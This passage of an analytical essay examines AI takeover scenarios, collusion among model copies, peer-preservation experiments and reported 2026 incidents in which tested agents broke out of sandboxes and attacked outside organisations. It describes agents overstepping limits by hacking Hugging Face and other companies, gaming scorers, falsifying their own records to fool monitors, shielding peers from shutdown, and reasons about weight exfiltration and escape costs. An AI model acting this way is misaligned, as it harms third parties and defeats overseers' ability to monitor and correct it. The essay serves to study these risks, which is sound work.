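People hardly resist in AI 2027, because Agent-5 has won over the government and the media. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 unlimited powers of persuasion, and says the plot would work even if it were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That seems plausible for the early steps, such as getting approval for wider use inside a company that is already enthusiastic. It seems much less plausible for early 2030, when people let polluting factories spread where they live.

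### Sable's route

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an advanced reasoning model, in the second of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable, too, reasons in numbers instead of words, so its overseers can't simply read its plans.

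Sable copies itself out of Galvanic's control and runs on computers elsewhere. At this stage it has no robots, and no government is building any for it. It gets money, which it uses to buy computing power and labour, and it gets people to do physical work, many of them without knowing what they are working for. It tries many ways of gaining power and eventually causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. The survivors need AI to help them cope with the disease and to fill the jobs of the dead, so they hand over more computing power and build more machines. Sable gets its robots this way at the end of the story, and after that it no longer needs people.

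Events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* happen in almost the reverse order of *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 attacks people after robots have made them unnecessary, whereas Sable attacks while it still needs people, and gets its robots as a result of the attack. Sable's timing is much harder to get right, because it has to weaken humanity enough to make people dependent on it while leaving enough of them alive and working to keep the power stations and chip factories running.

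Yudkowsky and Soares called this part of the book "One Extinction Scenario", and they don't claim that events would unfold this way. They claim to know how a conflict with a superintelligence would end, but not what would happen before then. They compare this to a game against a much stronger chess program, where an onlooker can predict the winner but not the moves. They add that a mind more capable than theirs would probably find better methods than any they could invent for a story.

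The chess comparison leaves out the starting position. Both sides in a chess game begin with the same pieces, and even the best program can lose if it starts without its queen and rooks. Sable starts with no land, factories or electricity of its own. The main dispute is whether intelligence can make up for such a handicap, and the comparison can't settle that. The argument therefore depends on the story, so the story's details matter more than the authors acknowledge.

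The book defends Sable's motive by arguing at length in other chapters that AI companies can't reliably choose their systems' goals. But the story assumes that Sable's copies cooperate without any of them turning against or exposing the others. It also assumes that Sable finds enough hardware to run on, and that its helpers don't share what they know with each other or go to the police in time. Sable also needs great skill in biology, where it would have to wait for laboratory tests.

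Lifland was explaining his own scenario when he gave reasons why Agent-4 doesn't escape, but they also count against the book's scenario, because an escaped Sable would soon fall behind the big companies' AIs. This objection is weaker if Sable is already capable enough to act before anyone builds a rival, and the book's story is most plausible on that assumption.

Most of the book's reviewers criticize its method more than any particular step. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory and parables instead of evidence, and they count the whole Sable story among the parables. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the book as a string of thought experiments and unexamined premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* also calls the story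 a sci-fi parable but takes the underlying worry more seriously, pointing out that companies want AI employees that can act on their own and that AIs are already getting better at this.

The distinction between the ending and the path answers part of this criticism, since a mistake in Sable's plan does not show that every plan would fail. But the same distinction means the story can't count as evidence, because no event could contradict it. Some of its premises can be compared with real systems. A 40-minute video adaptation changed parts of the story to bring Sable closer to existing AI. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the video* explains that the book's Sable has several abilities, such as reasoning in numbers, that the most powerful models of the time lacked but might plausibly gain within a few years.

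### The forecast and the events of 2026

*AI 2027* gives dates that readers can check, and its authors have revised them repeatedly. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for the decisive advances, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman programmer was 2030. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had studied the model before publication, expected progress to take longer because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. After publication, the pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the forecasting model in detail. Lifland accepted some of the objections and changed the model, but rejected titotal's view that such scenarios have little value. In July 2025, the authors made their median for the superhuman programmer a year and a half later.

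Then they began to move it earlier. Their revised model centres on an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, shortened the forecasts slightly more.

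The August update also contains a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He expects that gain to double every five months and equates the automated coder with a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19. Reaching 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The present speed-up is the least certain number. Kokotajlo drew on a study by the evaluation group METR that found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, and on a survey of Anthropic's staff whose answers averaged 4 times.

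If the automated coder arrives later, the robots do too. The scenario allows nine months from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence, but Lifland's median for a similar interval is two years. If those two years start from Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date, superintelligence arrives in mid-2030, and the scenario's further year of factory building would put production at a million robots a month in mid-2031. All the new forecasts describe development at full technical speed, with no government slowing it down. The authors want governments to slow it down, and in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That proposal is a recommendation and does not change their forecasts.

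In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August the group put the figure at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

The software predictions have held up best. The authors think the scenario's section for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They had expected the leading company to earn $35 billion in 2026, and one of them said in a reply to the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was running ahead of that prediction. AI's effect on the speed of research has lagged behind the scenario, partly because the authors have lowered their estimate of the effect in 2025.

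Their political predictions did worse. They expected China to have merged its AI projects and put most of its new chips into one vast site by mid-2026, but they see no sign of this. They also expected the leading company to be secure by then against criminal hacking groups and its own disgruntled employees. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents. This makes an escape like Sable's easier to imagine than it was in 2025, although Agent-4 never attempts one.

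Progress in robotics so far hardly tests *AI 2027*, because the scenario has no robot forecast for 2026 and its factories appear only after superintelligence. The closest it comes is a note in the slowdown ending, which assumes that by 2027 Tesla and other companies will have produced large fleets of robots and the factories to make them. The 82,000 humanoids forecast for all of 2026 would be less than a tenth of what the scenario's zones produce in a month. Epoch AI found that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach a million a month in about 2030. But Epoch AI assumed ordinary managers and engineers, and warned that such rapid growth from a tiny base is an unreliable guide. The scenario's faster schedule depends on superintelligent managers, which no factory has had.

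## Whether copies of a model would cooperate with each other

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would coordinate against humanity, and *AI 2027* treats 300,000 copies of a model as a single collective. Neither offers much evidence for this, though little existed at the time. More exists now, some of it on teamwork in jobs that people have given the agents and some on collusion. These are different abilities, and a model could be excellent at teamwork without ever colluding.

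### Teamwork on assigned problems

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and found it about 88 hours after the first agents were launched.

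OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a lot of work alone between messages.

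This is strong evidence that thousands of instances can contribute to one difficult result. But people chose the goal, formed the groups and decided when to change direction. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof and reject it if an agent made a mistake. Copies planning a takeover could not check their plan this way before acting. OpenAI's account also does not compare the result with that of a smaller team, so it is hard to tell how much the last 9,000 agents added.

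Two agents can fail at much easier tasks. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models small mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each model first worked alone with two copies of the map that each hid about half the squares. Then two instances of the same model received one copy each and had to agree on every move by talking. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, and performance dropped most for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

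In one conversation, two instances of Grok 3 misunderstood each other's coordinates because one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The first instance then accepted that a clear square on its own map was a wall. The two instances used different conventions despite having identical weights, and neither asked to agree on one. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's 2026 agents evidently communicate much better.

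Older models also differed in how large a group could reach agreement. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which the limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached consensus with 1,000, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally managed larger groups, so failures to cooperate are unlikely to protect people for long.

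### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Collusion also requires trust, since any participant could expose the others. Suppose two agents have secretly worked together and people question them separately. Each can stay silent or report the other. The points below measure how well each agent achieves whatever it wants.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
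| **A reports** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the agents are strangers, A does better by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 5 points for reporting instead of 3, and if B reports, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both report and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had stayed silent. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is one reason human conspiracies fail.

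Now suppose that A and B are exact copies in exactly the same situation, and that nothing in their reasoning is random. Whatever A decides, B decides too, so either both stay silent and get 3 points each, or both report and get 1 point each. A copy that understands this has a reason to stay silent. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in the 1980s.

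Staying silent can be the better choice even if the two copies don't always choose alike. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability *p*, staying silent gives an expected 3*p* points, and reporting gives *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Silence is better when *p* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A larger reward for betrayal would raise that threshold.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma between similar players is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to treat a choice as evidence of something the choice can't affect. He held that A should still report, because A's decision doesn't cause B's. Predicting what an AI system will do depends less on who is right than on how that particular model reasons, and its training could push it either way. Similarity can also make a conspiracy less likely,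 because if a developer has trained a model to report plots reliably, every copy will tend to report them.

Real copies are rarely in exactly the same situation because their instructions and records differ, and models usually choose their words partly at random. They also may not share a goal. If each copy aims to complete its own task, their goals are identical in one sense, but the copies may still compete, as two people do when both want the last seat on a train. To share a goal, they would have to aim for some state of the world, such as AI systems being in charge, and not only for success in their own assignments.

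### Settling on the same answer without a message

Experiments can test part of this theory by asking models to match each other's choices without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered a choice of five times, from Friday lunchtime to Wednesday evening, and players scored only if they chose the same one. People tend to choose an option that stands out, which here was Saturday night.

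The researchers' score multiplies the number of options by the probability that two randomly chosen players match. With five options, random choices score about 1 and complete agreement scores 5. On the Nottingham questions, people who were trying to coordinate averaged 2.18, models from the Llama family 2.50 and models from the Qwen family 2.14. On the Amsterdam questions, the figures were 1.85, 2.24 and 1.92. When the researchers pooled models from several families, humans clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions. Similar models therefore agree more easily than dissimilar ones, and exact copies would presumably agree even more often.

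Agreement was far from complete, though, and longer reasoning did not improve it. Models often wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list, assuming that another model would do the same. But the researchers had shuffled the lists, so two copies could follow the same rule for the same reason and still give different answers. In a takeover, what each copy had seen would differ far more.

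Both players in this game want to match, so the results show how well models can predict one another, not whether one copy would trust another that could gain by betraying it.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI agent against their users' wishes. It covered eight models: GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3, two of Claude 4.5, and three Chinese models. All eight sometimes acted to prevent another agent's shutdown, although nobody had asked them to.

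In most scenarios, the model had to evaluate the other agent's work, and a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. The researchers designed the work to deserve a low score. In others, the model had to manage files on a server that was about to close, and those files included the other agent's weights. It also had access to a record of its dealings with the agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Some models inflated the grades or switched off the shutdown mechanism. Some behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching, and some copied the weights to another server. Models did these things even when the trust score was low, but they did them more often with cooperative agents, in up to 99 per cent of runs.

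*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the work on five of the models and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got results that differed from their first ones when they reran the Gemini tests with an unchanged set-up.

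The replication also undermines the most alarming interpretation, that the models are loyal to other AIs. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review, and kept everything else the same. Across the four models tested this way, the rates of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between humans and AIs. The models therefore seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. This reluctance could still cause trouble if people needed one model's help to shut down another. In the runs where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it almost always wrote in its reasoning that its actions conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for ignoring them.

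The scenarios are also artificial. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that they take place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, a name also used in *AI 2027*. The name might have influenced a model trained on that story. More importantly, the scenarios involve one model helping another that does nothing in return, which is very different from many copies keeping to a plan.

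### The 1,200 agents that found one another

Something closer to that happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, as the next section describes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents cooperated. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single unreleased model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

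The agents could cooperate without a common ideology because many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Each of these agents had its own reason to look for a way to trick the automated scoring, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. The investigators used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could get more than one label. The AI labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 as trying to help other agents or the group.

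The agents soon formed an organisation in which one agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. They often had little to lose, because they believed they could no longer pass. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one reasoned before it agreed. The agent that had first suggested one type of experiment prepared its own version, then abandoned it minutes before finishing because the risk to its task was too great.

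Coordination also broke down at times. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another, judging by its written reasoning, was furious that its work had changed after it asked everyone to leave it alone. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature proves that two messages come from the same sender, but not that the sender shares anyone's aims, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

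No agent reported the others to a human, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a proposal to email a stranger for access to data. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during the main period took part.

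This is the best evidence so far that copies can collude at scale without a human organiser. However, the agents cooperated for days on a goal that would help most of them with their own assignments, whereas a takeover would require them to cooperate for much longer without that benefit. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents were so ready to help each other. If so, training for teamwork can make collusion more likely, even though the two abilities are distinct.

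### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can get useful work from very capable AIs without letting them conspire. He was answering a common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one.

Drexler argues that engineers can design against collusion. If people ask several systems the same question, any that lie must tell compatible lies, and a single honest answer can expose them. Developers can make such coordination harder by using systems with different training, knowledge and roles, and by denying them shared memory and private channels. They can also ask one-off questions, so that the systems have no continuing relationship to protect, and reward a system for finding faults in another's answer.

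A plot might be harder to keep secret when more agents know about it. If 1,000 agents know and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is about 37 per cent. For 10,000 agents, it falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But copies of one model are not independent. If their shared training makes reporting very unlikely in some situation, another thousand copies add little protection. This supports Drexler's emphasis on using different systems, and it makes a huge population of identical copies close to the worst case for his proposal.

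Yudkowsky had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and could strike bargains that exclude humans, who can't reason about it reliably. The logic of the prisoner's dilemma between copies would then also apply to systems with different goals, since each could predict whether the other would keep its side. Current models can't do this dependably. They can't work out one another's intentions from trillions of weights, and the July agents had trouble establishing even who had sent a message. Whether much more capable systems could do it is an open question, and Drexler's proposal is most in doubt if they can.

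A more immediate objection is that companies have commercial reasons to do the opposite of what Drexler recommends. One model is cheaper to train than ten, and teams are more productive when they share memory and communicate freely. OpenAI gave its mathematicians those advantages. The July incident also shows that separation can fail even when a developer intends it. It doesn't refute Drexler, though, because nearly all the agents came from one model, many had the same incentive to cheat, and none had an obvious way to report the others or a reward for doing so. His conditions remain largely untested at that scale.

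### What one exposed copy reveals

Trammell's point about shared biases suggests that the similarity which helps copies agree also gives them the same weaknesses. The July agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get round the nonexistent check. Messages between the agents helped spread the mistake, and having so many similar agents working on the problem did not correct it.

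Similarity also means that catching one copy plotting reveals more about the rest. A company that catches one spy among 10,000 employees learns little about the others, but if it catches one copy of a model plotting, the most likely explanation may lie in weights that every copy shares. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a hidden aim. Its test detects a hidden aim in 20 per cent of runs if the model has one, and gives a false positive in 0.1 per cent of runs if it doesn't. After a single positive result, the probability that the model, and therefore every copy of it, has a hidden aim rises to about 91 per cent.

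Developers can also repeat the test thousands of times, placing a copy in slightly different versions of a staged conspiracy, with invitations written by another copy they control. Copies in a real conspiracy would then have to account for the possibility that any invitation was a trap. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain questions isolated copies, which is a simpler version of the same idea.

One copy's misbehavior is weaker evidence about the other copies when the cause lies in that copy's situation. An impossible task and a message channel they discovered led ordinary test agents to collaborate in an attack, and the same model might have behaved well on a task it could solve. In Potter's experiments, a different record of past dealings was enough to change how often a model misbehaved. A developer that catches one copy misbehaving therefore has to find out whether the weights or the situation caused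 it before it can know how many of the others to distrust.

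## Models that broke out of test environments in 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first had to get out of the isolated computers in which OpenAI was testing them. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed six incidents in which models under test acted against real people or organisations without permission. All six happened during tests of hacking skill, for which the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

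### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Each of OpenAI's agents had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so most of the agents that broke out were stuck on their tasks.

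The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no internet connection. But they could install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and made it send requests on their behalf. Then they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, as OpenAI describes in its technical report. They went from initial access to one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

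In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for METR and Redwood Research, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Most continued the attack anyway. It died down because a large share of the agents stopped running at once early on 12 July, probably for an outside reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

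The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and The Decoder reports that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over a separate attack, in which agents took administrator control of one of its research clusters. Staff made the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it the next day.

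OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to the same hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to check models' reasoning on these tests. It says the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

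Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had learned to falsify their own records, which monitors depend on. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries. All of the falsifications were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

### Anthropic's first three incidents

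OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents across six runs and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Each model had to find a flag in a fictional network, and Anthropic had told it that the network was a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models had no barrier to break through.

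One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In all four it recognised that the company was real but carried on, in two of them reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry where Python programmers get software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

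The third model, an internal research system, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected anything.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

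In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under another name. One agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

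On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed that data was leaving through an anonymity network. They shut down every run within an hour. AISI has not established when the model understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls its evidence on this mixed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

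### A fourth incident, and a change of mind

In September, Anthropic disclosed another incident, this one from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on the same kind of exercise and had again been told that it had no internet access. The model tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic had missed the transcript in its July search, and staff came across it in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has studied this incident less closely than the others, so it is still unclear what the model believed about its targets.

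More importantly, the September disclosure retracted Anthropic's July explanation that its models attacked real systems because they took them for part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Other instances of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to conclude that the internet was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model kept interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

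The fact that the research model stopped on its own looks less reassuring now, because it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns of that moment. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

### How far the models got towards escape

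A complete escape, like Sable's in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, takes five steps. The models in these incidents managed two of them.

| Step | In the 2026 incidents | In controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the internet without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Enter other organisations' systems | Yes | Yes, on simulated networks |
| Copy the weights out | No | Yes, with weights that anyone can download |
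| Run a copy elsewhere | No | Yes, with fairly small models |
| Keep the copy running despite efforts to remove it | No | Not shown |

Only OpenAI's agents overcame a real barrier to reach the internet. Anthropic's models used access that was already open, and AISI had invited its models to leave their test environment. Anthropic says that none of the models in its first three incidents tried to copy itself or deliberately escape.

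The third step is difficult because an agent runs commands in a sandbox, while its weights are usually stored on other machines. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model normally can't read its weights, so it can't copy itself the way a program copies a file. The paper explores an alternative in which a model writes the code and training data for a new model. Its first experiments use models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, whose only skill is to repeat the process. If a large model used this method, the new model would have to learn from scratch everything the original knew, so this is hardly a shortcut for a model the size of Kimi K3.

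An escaping AI would therefore have to break into the machines that hold the weights and send out a very large file. Agents gained administrator access at OpenAI, which an AI might use to start looking for weights, although OpenAI mentions no attempt to take them. One file that the agents took from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, and Kimi K3's weights are more than 2,000 times as large. Developers can also make this kind of theft harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default and that fewer accounts have standing access to the weights.

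No copies of the models got out, but some of the agents' work survived. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents at AISI did something similar when they reused an earlier agent's accounts. A developer that keeps launching new instances can therefore end up supplying the labour for a project that old instances began, even if no model ever leaves the developer's computers.

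### What a copy would need

To run somewhere else, a model needs storage for its weights, enough chips to hold them in fast memory, electricity, and either money to pay for these or stolen access to them. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each of the eight chips in AMD's machine draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the machine needs 16 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a dozen American homes. If a cloud company charges $4 an hour per chip, renting the machine would cost $768 a day, and renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $6,100 a day.

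Those are modest sums for a business, but they buy very few instances. With six long-running instances on each eight-chip machine, a thousand instances would need 167 machines. These would cost about $128,000 a day at the same prices and draw 2.7 megawatts. The copies would have to earn or steal the money. During its attack, Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, and all of them failed.

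The newest replication tests used hijacked computers, which cost the hijacker nothing. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into a vulnerable machine on a network, install a model there and start it with the same instructions and supporting software. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Among models a generation older, Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent and GPT-5 in none. A successful copy could also attack the next machine and install another copy there.

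This shows that an agent can carry out the whole sequence without human help. But the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights, which anyone can download, rather than their own. The target machines had known types of weakness. Air and colleagues also used models small enough to fit on fairly common hardware, whereas a hijacked office server could not run Kimi K3. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a leading model could get its weights out of its developer's storage, which is the hardest step.

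Breaking into other systems is becoming less of an obstacle for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack. One set of tests measures whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

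The models' limits were clearer in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the harder "Elite" class. Breaking into a developer's weight storage while staff keep watch would presumably be closer in difficulty to the hardest challenges than to the easiest.

### Errors of set-up, or a failure of containment

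Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and much of the evidence supports that. The testers had removed safeguards that customers' versions have, then gave the models impossible tasks, false information or an open connection. Every model was still working on its assigned exercise. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software. On this view, better testing practice would prevent most such incidents.

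Some of the cause lies in the models' weights. OpenAI reviewed training records and found that the model behind the attack had probed forbidden infrastructure increasingly often during one training run, because doing so sometimes earned a reward. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating had been rewarded or could have been. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while the model it started from did not misbehave as much. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing its own incidents as failures of both security and alignment.

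Newer models behave better, though not reliably. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors about 30 per cent. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better at respecting the boundaries of a task, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers still caught it overstepping those boundaries.

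Because the models had no larger plan, the incidents are weak evidence that an AI would try to escape. They are much better evidence about whether a sandbox would hold one that did, since OpenAI's sandbox failed against agents that were only trying to get a passing score. OpenAI took until 20 July to understand what those agents had done, even though they had crashed the service they depended on and left tens of thousands of messages in it. An AI trying to escape would have reason to hide its activity better.

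Many of the July agents were running out of their computing allowance and passed unfinished work to agents that had more. For an agent in that position, running a copy of itself on someone else's hardware would be a useful way to finish the task, even if it had no wish for freedom.

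## General-purpose models controlling robots

The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 acted only through computers. To move physical objects, an AI must also be able to operate a machine, perhaps one that nobody trained it to use. Developers train the VLAs described in the first section specifically for robots. General-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini learn mostly from text, images and code, but they can write a control program for a robot, pass instructions to a VLA, or choose each movement themselves from camera images. People chose the tasks in all the main tests of these abilities, so the tests measure whether an AI could use robots but not whether it would turn them against anyone. A later section mentions an experiment in which a robot dog avoided shutdown.

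### Project Fetch

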